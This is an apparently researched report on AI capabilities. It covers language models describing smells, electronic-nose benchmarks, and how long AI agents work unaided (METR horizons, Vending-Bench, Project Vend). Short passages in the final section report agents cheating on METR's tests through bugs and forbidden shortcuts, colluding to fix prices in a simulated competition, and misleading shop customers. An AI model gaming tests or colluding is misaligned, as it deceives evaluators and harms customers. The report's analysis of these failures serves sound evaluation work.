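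The models did badly on mixtures, apparently because they judged similarity by counting shared molecules. They were right about 85% of the time when two similar mixtures had many molecules in common, but almost never when similar mixtures had few. The specialised mixture models exist largely to avoid this mistake.

Makri and colleagues put each question in two forms, one with the compound's name and one with its SMILES code, a line of characters that represents the atoms and bonds. The code for hexan-2-one is CCCCC(=O)C. They used a version of SMILES that distinguishes mirror-image molecules such as the two carvones. All 21 configurations did better with names, by about 7 percentage points on average. A model that worked out smells from structure should do about as well with either form. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models mainly rely on associations between words.

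The weaker models do seem to rely on names. Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.7% with names and only 33.8% with codes. The strongest models are harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 lost just 2.4 points with codes, and GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro also kept more than 95% of their scores. They may have reasoned from the structure, or translated the code into a name and recalled the smell. Giving models more time to reason added at most about two points. This is somewhat more consistent with recall, but it would also happen if the models had no useful chemical rules to reason with. Most of the answers come from published databases, which the models may have seen in training. A cleaner test would use molecules whose smells nobody has published, as Lee and colleagues did.

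Results also depend on the languages used. Makri and colleagues ran the 138-descriptor task in 21 languages and combined the answers by vote. A DeepSeek model ranked a correct descriptor above an incorrect one about 78% of the time using only the Germanic languages, and 83% of the time using all 21. Different languages seem to preserve slightly different knowledge about smells.

The main results include no human scores, so it is hard to say whether 64.4% is good. A perfumer who sees only the names would be a fair comparison for recall, while a person who sniffs the samples would be doing a different task. Even that person wouldn't score 100%, because the "correct" answers on strength and pleasantness are group averages, and individuals often disagree with them. Scores for newer models don't seem to have been published, so this result probably understates what the best chatbots can do now.

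### Writing a description

A list of descriptors can leave out a lot. "Fruity, sulphurous" could mean a ripe pineapple with a faint whiff of struck matches, or the reverse. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026) introduced ODIEU, a benchmark for full descriptions that covers more than 10,000 molecules from three reference collections. Many molecules appear in more than one collection, which gave the researchers 4,324 pairs of descriptions of the same molecule by different people.

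They first had a language model turn the collections' clipped phrases into sentences. A second model then converted each description into a list of numbers, and they measured the similarity of two descriptions by how closely their lists pointed in the same direction. They had trained the second model to give similar numbers to descriptions of the same molecule, because an off-the-shelf version could barely distinguish these from descriptions of random molecules. Two people's descriptions of the same molecule had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for descriptions of unrelated molecules.

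Mascart and colleagues' own system, CIRANO, writes descriptions from a molecule's structure and scored 0.51 against the human texts. That is about three-quarters of the way from the score for unrelated descriptions to the score for human agreement, and a larger scoring model gave nearly the same proportion. The results section describes this as slightly below human performance, which is more accurate than the abstract's "comparable to humans". Llama 3.3, given SMILES codes without examples, scored 0.33. The team also produced descriptions from recordings of mouse brains responding to 59 odours, and these scored 0.43, higher than Llama's.

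In *ScentGen*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent chatbots on a similar task in September 2026. Their specialised system, also called ScentGen, covered a molecule's known descriptors somewhat better than GPT-5.5, with an F1 of 0.62 against 0.58. Given an odourless molecule, several of the general models described creamy, sour or fruity smells. They also asked 73 people with a background in chemistry or biology to compare descriptions from six systems, and ScentGen received 51% of the votes.

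We can learn little from these results about whether the descriptions fit the smells. A GPT model drafted the reference texts from lists of descriptors, and chemists then corrected them. The 73 judges saw each molecule's code and descriptors but smelled nothing, so they could tell whether a description was fluent and consistent with the list, but not whether someone smelling the molecule would recognise the description.

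*Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could identify scents from people's descriptions, rather than describe scents itself. Forty participants sniffed scents from a set of 20 and described them aloud without naming them. With up to three guesses per round, the system found the right scent in 22 of 80 rounds (27.5%), nine of them on the first guess. Three different random guesses would succeed 15% of the time. The system always recognised lemon but never rose, jasmine or rosemary, and it guessed peppermint 30 times. When one participant described rosemary as a fresh, very green plant that you might put in a stew or with chicken, the system guessed eucalyptus.

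The 27.5% result is weak evidence about today's chatbots because Zhong and colleagues used a model that only measures how similar two texts are. They compared each participant's words with a catalogue entry about the scent's botanical source. The entry for rosemary named the plant and its oil but did not mention stews or a green smell. The researchers also didn't test how often another person would have guessed correctly from the same descriptions, though many cooks would presumably have identified the rosemary.

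### Which human should the AI match?

People disagree about smells more than they do about colours. The same molecule can smell very different to two people, partly for genetic reasons. People also use words differently, and a critic quoted in *More than meets the AI* warns that smell descriptors are culturally biased. Average ratings are much more consistent. In the 1980s Andrew Dravnieks published an atlas for which 140 people rated 159 odorants on 146 descriptors, including "wet dog". The average profiles were similar for different groups of raters, according to *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*.

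One option is to require an AI to agree with a randomly chosen person as closely as another person would. ODIEU works roughly like this, although it uses the compilers of professional reference works rather than randomly chosen people. But this standard becomes very easy to meet for smells that people hardly agree on.

Lee and colleagues instead compared the network with individual panellists, by how close each came to the panel's mean. This favours the network, which learned from data on thousands of molecules to predict a typical response, while each panellist's ratings also reflect personal quirks. Suppose people's ratings consist of a shared part plus independent personal noise, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.25. Each person's correlation with the mean of a very large panel is then √0.25, or 0.5. A model with a correlation of 0.55 with that mean would beat the typical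 panellist. But its correlation with any one person's ratings would be only 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.28, barely above the 0.25 between two people. Mascart and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. The average of two collections' descriptions matched the third at 0.61, compared with 0.58 for a single collection.

The strictest option is to require that the AI match the panel's mean as well as the panel matches itself. When Lee and colleagues' panel rated the same molecules again, its mean ratings correlated at 0.80 with the first set. The network's correlation with the panel was 0.52 for sulphur compounds, the class on which it did best. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the network clearly has room to improve. A mean can also mislead, because if half the panel finds a musk overpowering and the other half can't smell it, the mean is a moderate rating that nobody gave.

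The panel's mean still seems the best target for a forecasting question, because two judges who recruited separate panels would get similar answers. The trained panellist is a reasonable competitor for the AI, provided that the question requires the AI to win clearly.

### Three possible resolution criteria

A question about predicting descriptors could require a model to rate at least 300 new molecules from structure alone. To pass, the model would have to come closer to a trained panel's mean rating than the median panellist does on more than half of the molecules. The principal odor map met this criterion by 2023, but so narrowly that a repeat with other molecules could fail. Raising the threshold from half to 60% would mostly remove luck as a factor, and the 2023 result would not have passed.

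For free-text descriptions, the criterion could be that a model's texts about unseen molecules resemble human texts, on ODIEU's scale, at least as closely as two people's texts resemble each other. In March 2026, CIRANO fell short, scoring 0.51 against 0.58 for pairs of people. A model might meet the criterion soon, since CIRANO writes with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but a better language model won't help much if the difficulty lies in the chemistry. A developer could also train a system to score well on the scale without making its descriptions more useful to people.

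In the most convincing test, an AI would receive the chemical composition of 100 substances whose smells nobody has published and describe each smell in up to 50 words. For each description, untrained volunteers would sniff four samples, including the one described and at least one other from the same family of smells, and pick the one that fits. A trained panellist, who could smell the substances, would write descriptions for the same test. The AI would pass if volunteers picked the right sample at least as often with its descriptions as with the panellist's. Nobody seems to have run such a test, so this criterion remains unmet. *Overview of AI-Based Scent Creation* describes the nearest precedent, in which an AI did the reverse, designing mixtures of essential oils to fit given descriptors. In blind tests, untrained volunteers matched the mixtures to the intended descriptors more often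 than chance would explain.

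## Can a machine smell what is in front of it?

A program that predicts a molecule's odour descriptors needs the molecule's identity as input, but a machine that smells has to work from the air alone. Existing machines can do this in favourable conditions. Cheap sensors can tell many foods apart in a closed container, and laboratory instruments can identify the compounds in a sample, given time. But nobody seems to have shown a portable device that names ordinary smells in an unfamiliar room as well as a person can.

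### From gas to guess

An electronic nose is an array of gas sensors with a program that recognises smells from their combined signal. Many use sensors made of a metal oxide such as tin dioxide. Oxygen from the air sticks to the oxide's hot surface and traps some of its electrons, which raises its electrical resistance. Alcohol vapour or carbon monoxide reacts with that oxygen and frees the electrons, so the resistance falls. Others use polymers that swell as they absorb vapour, which also changes their resistance.

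Both kinds of sensor respond to many gases, so neither can identify a molecule by itself. The information is in the pattern of responses across the array. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SmellNet*, trained a network to recognise foods from six gas channels, then hid one channel at a time. Accuracy fell from 51% to 22% without the channel from the sensor designed to detect bottled gas. Foods give off hardly any bottled gas, so that sensor was evidently responding to something else.

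The device also has to know what the air was like beforehand. Ozguroglu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *New York Smells*, describe a widely used summary called a smellprint, which has one number per sensor:

(R_max − R₀) / R₀

R₀ is the sensor's average resistance in the background air, and R_max is its peak near the object. If the resistance averages 200 ohms in the room and peaks at 206 beside an orange, the number is 0.03. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, then picks the substance that best fits the whole set of numbers. Newer systems give a neural network the readings over time, because substances also differ in how quickly they raise the signal.

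Smells that are easy for people to recognise may be hard for such a device, and vice versa. One of Feng and colleagues' models recognised the herb angelica 96% of the time but mint only 9%, although most people would presumably find mint easier. Mint apparently scored so low because it barely changed the nitrogen dioxide sensor's reading.

### Why it fails outside the laboratory

Sensors drift, so the same gas gives different readings as they age and collect residue. They also respond to water vapour and temperature. In the first version of SmellNet, pressure, humidity and temperature, not the gases, were the largest source of variation in the readings. If somebody recorded all the cashews on damp afternoons, a classifier could learn to identify them by the humidity instead of the smell. *Machine Olfaction and Embedded AI Are Shaping the New Global Sensing Industry*, by Mershin, Stefanou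 and colleagues (2025), mentions a medical case in which models meant to detect prostate cancer had at first learned the background odours of particular groups of patients.

Background air is a problem even when the sensors are stable. If an orange is in a kitchen where someone has just fried onions, the sensors respond to both smells at once. Subtracting the background helps if it stays constant, but air moves, and a smell usually arrives in brief, uneven bursts. *Odour sensing in turbulent plumes with high-speed electronic nose* (2026) describes wind-tunnel recordings that pair an electronic nose with laser measurements of the gas around it, so that researchers can work out how the sensors distort a rapidly changing signal.

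Weak sensitivity makes these problems worse. People can smell some sulphur compounds at a few parts per trillion, far below what cheap metal-oxide sensors usually register. A closed container helps because the vapour builds up, but in a kitchen it spreads out.

### Better hardware

Laboratories avoid many of these problems with gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC–MS). The instrument sends a vapour through a long, thin tube, and different compounds emerge at different times. It then breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses, which usually identify the compound. These ratings come from *Hypersensory Intelligence*, a programme thesis in which Claire Donoghue, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), compares GC–MS with portable sensors.

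| | Polymer sensors | Metal-oxide sensors | GC–MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Low | Average | High |
| Ability to tell compounds apart | Low | Average | High |
| Portability | Good | Good | Poor |
| Cost | Low | Low | High |
| Speed | Real time | Real time | Results come later |
| Drift | Yes | Yes | Minor |

The scent company Osmo used GC–MS for its best-known demonstration. In October 2024 it announced that it had "teleported" the scent of a fresh plum. Osmo said that the instrument analysed the vapour from the fruit, software turned the result into a recipe, and a robot mixed a copy from stock ingredients without human intervention.

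If the account is right, Osmo showed that a machine can carry out every step from sampling a smell to copying it, for at least one fruit. This doesn't show that the machine recognised the smell as plum, because copying a smell doesn't require identifying it. Osmo also doesn't seem to have published a blind test of whether people could tell the copy from the original, or a list of the smells that didn't work. *AI bridges the olfactory gap* (2025), in the trade magazine Envirotec, reported that the firm had released very little detail about its technology, so outsiders can't judge how far the demonstration generalises.

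A third approach puts animal smell receptors into an electronic or optical device. Mershin and colleagues say that such devices can detect nearly single molecules, and that this puts machines "on par with trained detection dogs". Seven of the ten authors work for RealNose.ai, which is developing these devices, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. The detection result also doesn't fully support the comparison, because a dog searching luggage has to recognise a faint target among hundreds of stronger smells, and a sensor could respond to a single molecule without being able to do that. Mershin and colleagues distinguish the limit of detection from the limit of recognition, but say only that both "are being overcome".

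### Fifty foods in a box

SmellNet is probably the best public test of what cheap sensors can do. Feng and colleagues put each of 50 foods (nuts, spices, herbs, fruits and vegetables) in a transparent container with their sensors and recorded it for ten minutes on six different days, airing out the container between sessions. They trained models on the recordings from five days and tested them on identifying the foods from the sixth.

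The best model in the current version was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. It had trained with both the sensor readings and published chemical data on the same foods. Without the chemical data, the same network was right 56.1% of the time, although for some other networks the extra data made no difference or lowered accuracy.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The test day has one recording of each food, which the researchers cut into about ten overlapping segments, so the score depends on only 50 recordings. When they held out each day in turn, the network trained on sensors alone averaged 53.0%, with daily scores ranging from 43.6% to 58.0%.

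The first version of the paper also directly compares the models with people, which is rare. A week after collecting the training data, the researchers tested the models on new readings and asked five blindfolded students to identify the foods by smell. The possible answers were the same 50 names for both. The test used only nuts and spices because much of the other food had spoiled.

| | Nuts, original recordings | Nuts, a week later | Spices, original recordings | Spices, a week later |
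|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network, raw readings | 95.6% | 10.7% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| LSTM network, changes in readings | 34.9% | 5.9% | 50.5% | 25.4% |
| Transformer network, changes in readings | 55.3% | 7.8% | 61.0% | 16.9% |
| Simple network trained with GC–MS data, changes in readings | 33.8% | 9.2% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
| Students | – | 6.7% | – | 25.0% |

A week later, the network that had recognised almost every nut gave the wrong answer about nine times in ten. With spices, the researchers got better results by subtracting from each reading the one taken 25 seconds earlier, which cancels slow shifts in the background.

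Feng and colleagues conclude that their models can outperform people at this task, but the evidence for that is thin. No model beat the students on both nuts and spices, and both the models and the students were bad at naming nuts by smell. On spices, the best of eight combinations of model and input beat the students by less than half a percentage point. The students' percentages correspond to four correct answers out of 60 for nuts and 15 out of 60 for spices. The students had no practice, while the models had trained on the foods.

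Accuracy drops again with mixtures. The researchers combined 12 odorants into 43 mixtures of two or three ingredients, at various strengths, and tested whether models could estimate the proportions. When errors of up to ten percentage points were allowed, the best accuracy was 50.2% for combinations that had appeared in training and 16.0% for new combinations of the same ingredients.

*Where Mixture Recognition Fails* (2026) examines the errors of four types of model. On new pairs, the models typically recognised one ingredient and then added a familiar partner that wasn't there. In the official test, even the first ingredient was often wrong. A common scoring method hides these errors because it gives the model the number of ingredients and awards credit for each correct one. A model that got exactly one ingredient right in every pair would score 50% without ever fully identifying a mixture.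 According to the audit, this kind of score concealed wrong ingredients in 90–96% of mixtures.

### Out of the box

Ozguroglu and colleagues took an electronic nose with 32 polymer sensors to parks, libraries, dining halls, flats and streets in New York. At each object, they sampled the surrounding air for ten seconds through a side inlet, then held the device's snout to the object and took two ten-second samples from different positions. A camera recorded the object. They collected 7,000 pairs of smells and images from 3,500 objects in 60 sessions over two months.

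Training with the images taught the smell model to give a smell and its matching photo similar lists of numbers, so nobody had to describe thousands of smells by hand. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, supplied the object and material labels. People checked 50 of the material labels and agreed with 84% of them.

From smell alone, the best models identified the type of object 19.8% of the time, about ten times the rate of guessing, and its material 14.0% of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing. Given a smell and 933 photos, the best model ranked the right photo 28th or higher in half of the cases. Random ordering would put it around 467th. These results are clear evidence that the sensors pick up useful information outside a laboratory, but the models are far from recognizing objects reliably.

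One model was 99.5% accurate at recognising the type of place, such as a park or a library, but that score is weak evidence about smell in general. The training and test sets contain different objects from the same sessions, so a model can succeed by recognising the air of a particular visit. Even a network with random, untrained weights reached 74.5%. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest splitting the data differently. It may also have raised the object scores, since a model that recognises the air in a library is likely to be right if it predicts "book". Nobody appears to have published object scores for entirely new places, and the study didn't test people.

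Electronic noses do much better on a narrow task in one place. One team repeatedly sampled two species of grass growing on the same lawn and held out one session for testing. Their best classifier classified 39 of 42 samples correctly.

Work in 2026 has mostly put language models on top of similar sensors. *Smell with Genji* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that joins people in a Japanese incense-matching game and discusses the scents. The classifier it relies on identified five incenses with about 40% accuracy in controlled conditions, where guessing would give 20%. The team recorded unburnt incense in sealed containers, so burning incense in an open room would probably be harder to identify. *Beyond Omni* (2026) trains a general model for several senses on SmellNet's data from 50 foods, again using the sixth day as the test. Neither project adds much new smell data.

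### A shortage of data or of sensors?

*The missing sense in machine intelligence* (ARIA, 2026) argues that smell has lacked the standard sensors and shared data that made computer vision possible. Cameras became standard, people uploaded huge numbers of photos, and researchers used these to train models that worked on many tasks. Electronic noses have existed since 1982, but ARIA calls them "a scatter of clever, one-off systems" because each group tends to build a device for one purpose and collect data that is incompatible with other groups' data.

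The published datasets support this diagnosis. SmellNet's 828,000 readings come from only about 1,400 recordings, because each reading is one moment in a recording. Most of the readings come from short sessions with mixtures, sampled ten times a second. Medicine has even less public data. *Breath-Dx* (2026), which introduces a larger collection for detecting disease from breath, found only one earlier public electronic-nose dataset for the purpose, with 78 patients. Ozguroglu and colleagues add that what a model learns from one type of sensor doesn't transfer easily to another.

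ARIA has committed £65 million to a four-year programme, according to *Olfactory Perception* (Donoghue, 2026). Up to £27 million of this is for an open dataset covering health, food and the environment. The target is a million samples, close to the 1.2 million images in the ImageNet competition that helped computer vision advance rapidly. Donoghue's thesis calls this target "exceptionally ambitious", and the budget allows at most £27 per sample, which looks tight for a project that includes laboratory analysis. Up to six teams will first spend three months designing the dataset and producing a pilot. By late November 2026, ARIA's *Olfactory Perception* page listed the call as closed, but the agency had not yet announced the teams.

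It is less clear that data is the main shortage. ARIA's programme summary, also titled *Olfactory Perception*, states that the barrier "is not a lack of sensors", yet Donoghue writes that smell has no equivalent of the camera and that researchers are still inventing the sensors. According to her thesis, a traditional metal-oxide array has only two or three independent dimensions, while some arrays of colour-changing chemicals have more than 18. SmellNet has the same problem, since four of its main gas channels rise and fall almost together. A million recordings from such an array could teach a model to handle drift and humidity, but they couldn't recover chemical differences that the sensors never registered.

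ARIA's plan partly allows for this. The teams are to start with high-resolution instruments, including GC–MS, and use the results to decide what a portable sensor needs to detect. Where possible, they will also store physical samples so that researchers can measure them again with future sensors. That seems sensible, although breath and ripe fruit are hard to store. Faster AI research might improve the models, but people would still have to collect the samples.

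### What would count as smelling?

The easiest useful milestone would test whether a device still works months after training. It could require an electronic nose to identify SmellNet's 50 foods in a closed container with 90% accuracy, on ten days spread over six months. Fresh samples would come from shops that the developer hadn't used, and nobody could recalibrate the device. Current systems fall far short, scoring 63.3% on a held-out day and much lower after a week. Reaching the milestone would require recording many specimens over months with several copies of the same device. Better sensors would help, but the grass result suggests that existing ones may be adequate for a fixed list in a fixed setting.

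A test of ordinary smelling should compare the device with untrained adults in an unfamiliar room. Judges could choose 20 common household smells, such as coffee, vinegar, bleach and burnt toast, and buy or prepare the samples themselves. They would present each smell five times in each of three homes the developer had never visited, for a total of 300 trials, and mix in some trials of plain room air. The device would get one minute per trial and no camera. At least 30 blindfolded adults would take the same test, choosing from the same list of names, because people are much better at picking a smell's name from a list than at recalling it. The device would pass if it were right at least as often as the average adult.

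Nobody seems to have run this test. The comparison with five students is the nearest precedent, but it covered only nuts and spices, and the researchers had already recorded the same foods. The time limit matters because a laboratory team with a GC–MS could probably identify many of the samples eventually. A portable device would need greater sensitivity, more independent sensors and training data from hundreds of homes. A harder version of the test would present two smells at once, without disclosing the number, and count only fully correct answers. The mixture results suggest that current models would nearly always fail, though people might not do very well either.

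ARIA's own final challenge sets a different standard, requiring teams to adapt their systems to three unfamiliar tasks using little data. ARIA will compare the systems with a biological benchmark, such as a trained dog, and score how many targets they find, how many false alarms they raise and how many training samples they need. The rules don't yet name the tasks or the pass mark, so forecasters can't use them to resolve a question. If the programme keeps to its schedule, the challenge should take place around 2030. Because the programme aims at useful detection rather than imitating human perception, a system could pass by detecting spoiled food and disease even if it couldn't tell coffee from burnt toast.

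## How long can an AI agent keep working without human help?

In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red. It took about 112,000 steps over several months, though a keen child could finish the game in a few weeks. In June Fable, a newer Anthropic model, finished the remake, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours of play. Cotra, who describes both runs in Planned Obsolescence, thinks that is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need.

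The question of how long an agent can work may refer to any of four quantities, and this run's scores on them differ greatly.

| Quantity | What it measures | Opus 4.7 on Pokémon Red |
|---|---|---|
| Human task length | How long a person would need for the same task | Perhaps 50 hours |
| Clock time | How long the agent runs | Several months |
| Steps before going astray | How many actions the agent takes before an error it can't recover from | More than 112,000, if nobody intervened |
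| Human rescues | How often someone has to restart, repair or redirect the agent | Unclear |

When AI agents complete a programming task, they typically work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent only two or three. Completing such a task doesn't show whether the agent could run unattended for a week.

Long runs depend more on recovering from errors than on avoiding them. If each step had an independent chance p of ruining the run, the chance of surviving n steps would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Even with p at one in 10,000, an agent would survive 112,000 steps only about once in 73,000 attempts. Opus 4.7 almost certainly made mistakes more often than that, but mistakes in Pokémon are easy to recover from. A player who loses a battle goes back to the last healing centre and tries again. A shopkeeper who pays a dishonest supplier, by contrast, may never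 get the money back.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

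METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person's hour and another's four hours average out at two hours. It then connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages each step, and runs the agent six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human task length, which we can write as

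P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here t is the task's human length, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes k roughly 0.6. On the same curve, success is 33% on a 40-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a 12-hour horizon clearly doesn't guarantee reliability, even on much shorter tasks.

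A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length as its 50% horizon. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown quickly. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the Opus 4.6 figure, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra now works at METR.

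| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes – 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes – 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes – 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes – 12 hours 9 minutes |
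| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. On METR's larger task set, introduced in January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

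### What the horizon leaves uncertain

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. METR's January set has 228 tasks, but only 31 should take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. As models began to solve most of the long tasks, the confidence intervals widened, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. METR's David Rein wrote, in a post quoted by Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The November update added much longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

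*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might also change if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. The reanalysis couldn't test for this bias.

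The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

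A measured horizon can be almost meaningless if the model cheats. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

The biggest limitation is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. They come with full instructions and a definite result, and the people METR hires know as little about the background as a new freelancer would. In November METR added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models had still improved, since Claude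 Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizon with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the models' horizon on this real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Naam estimated these models' METR horizons from a different index, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible for anyone. But these two problems would have to account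 for a 33-fold or 41-fold difference to close the gap, and OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

### The cost objection

Horizon charts also leave out what the work costs. METR wants to measure the best performance a model can reach, so it gives agents more computing until their results stop improving. If each new model needs far more computing to reach its horizon, the chart could show agents completing day-long tasks years before anyone can afford to use them for such tasks.

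METR's 2025 results for GPT-5 included a chart of performance against spending, which can be used to estimate what an agent costs per hour of human work. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost around $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and around $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost as little as $40 an hour on shorter tasks and about $350 at the limit of its ability. At that limit the agent fails half the time, so each success costs about twice as much, plus the cost of finding out which attempts worked. On this chart, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour.

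The evidence is weak, because the chart covers only a few models and METR may have had to guess OpenAI's prices. A later analysis of METR's data found the opposite, with no rise in the cost of AI relative to human labour across successive leading models. Even when spending on each task was capped at one thirty-second of what a person would cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. So cost probably doesn't explain the trend, though it still matters for any particular job. A forecasting question about sustained operation should set a budget, for the same reason that a question about a robot cook should.

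### A simulated year in business

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them separately. Running a shop is somewhere between that and a single long task. Each decision is small, but a bad order in March can leave the shop without money in April, so the agent has to keep track of what it has done.

Vending-Bench, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, measures this with a simulated vending machine. An agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the human baseline. But according to systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*, every model's results varied widely from run to run, and its errors could compound after it misread the state of the business. An agent might assume a delivery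 had arrived when it hadn't, then get stuck in a loop instead of checking. One tried to contact the FBI because the simulation kept charging the daily fee. Nobody stepped in to correct these agents, so a misunderstanding that a human manager could have quickly cleared up might ruin the rest of the run.

The second version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers and late or failed deliveries, and scores each model by its average over five simulated years. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days' payments. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* puts a full run at 3,000–6,000 messages, or about 8–16 per simulated day. The agent gets no help from a user and can see only a limited amount of recent text, so it has to rely on its own notes for the rest.

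By August 2026 the leading models could do much more than stay solvent. In a competitive version of the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models also tried to fix prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. The owner of a real business might well have had to step in over the price-fixing, but a score based only on money would ignore or even reward it.

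### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend to test such an agent outside a simulation. For about a month in spring 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge.

The shop lost money. Anthropic had told Claudius that it could sell more unusual things than office snacks. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts, and it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. For about a day, it apparently believed that it was a person. It promised to deliver orders wearing a blazer and a tie, and tried to contact the building's security staff when employees questioned this. It went back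 to normal without a restart after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. It learned less from ordinary mistakes. After an employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there, it announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days.

In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for keeping records and checking prices, added another agent as chief executive, and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. The improvement seems to have come more from the tools and procedures than from the chief executive, which approved most of the generous requests it received. People still had to prevent mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee mentioned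 that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States.

Since then Andon Labs has moved on to real cafés, stores and radio stations. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, explains how these businesses' operating histories can become repeatable tests. Such tests could keep some of the realism of a shop. But the customers in a recording can't react to what a new agent does, so the designers would still have to simulate part of the world.

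### Open goals and lost days

While a shopkeeper always has customers and suppliers to respond to, the models in AI Digest's AI Village get a broad goal and have to decide how to pursue it. Each has its own computer, and they usually work on a goal for a week or more. AI Digest's *Forecast the abilities and effects of AI* (2025) covers one such week in December 2025. A staff member told the agents to write forecasts and scenarios about AI, and they then worked almost entirely on their own.

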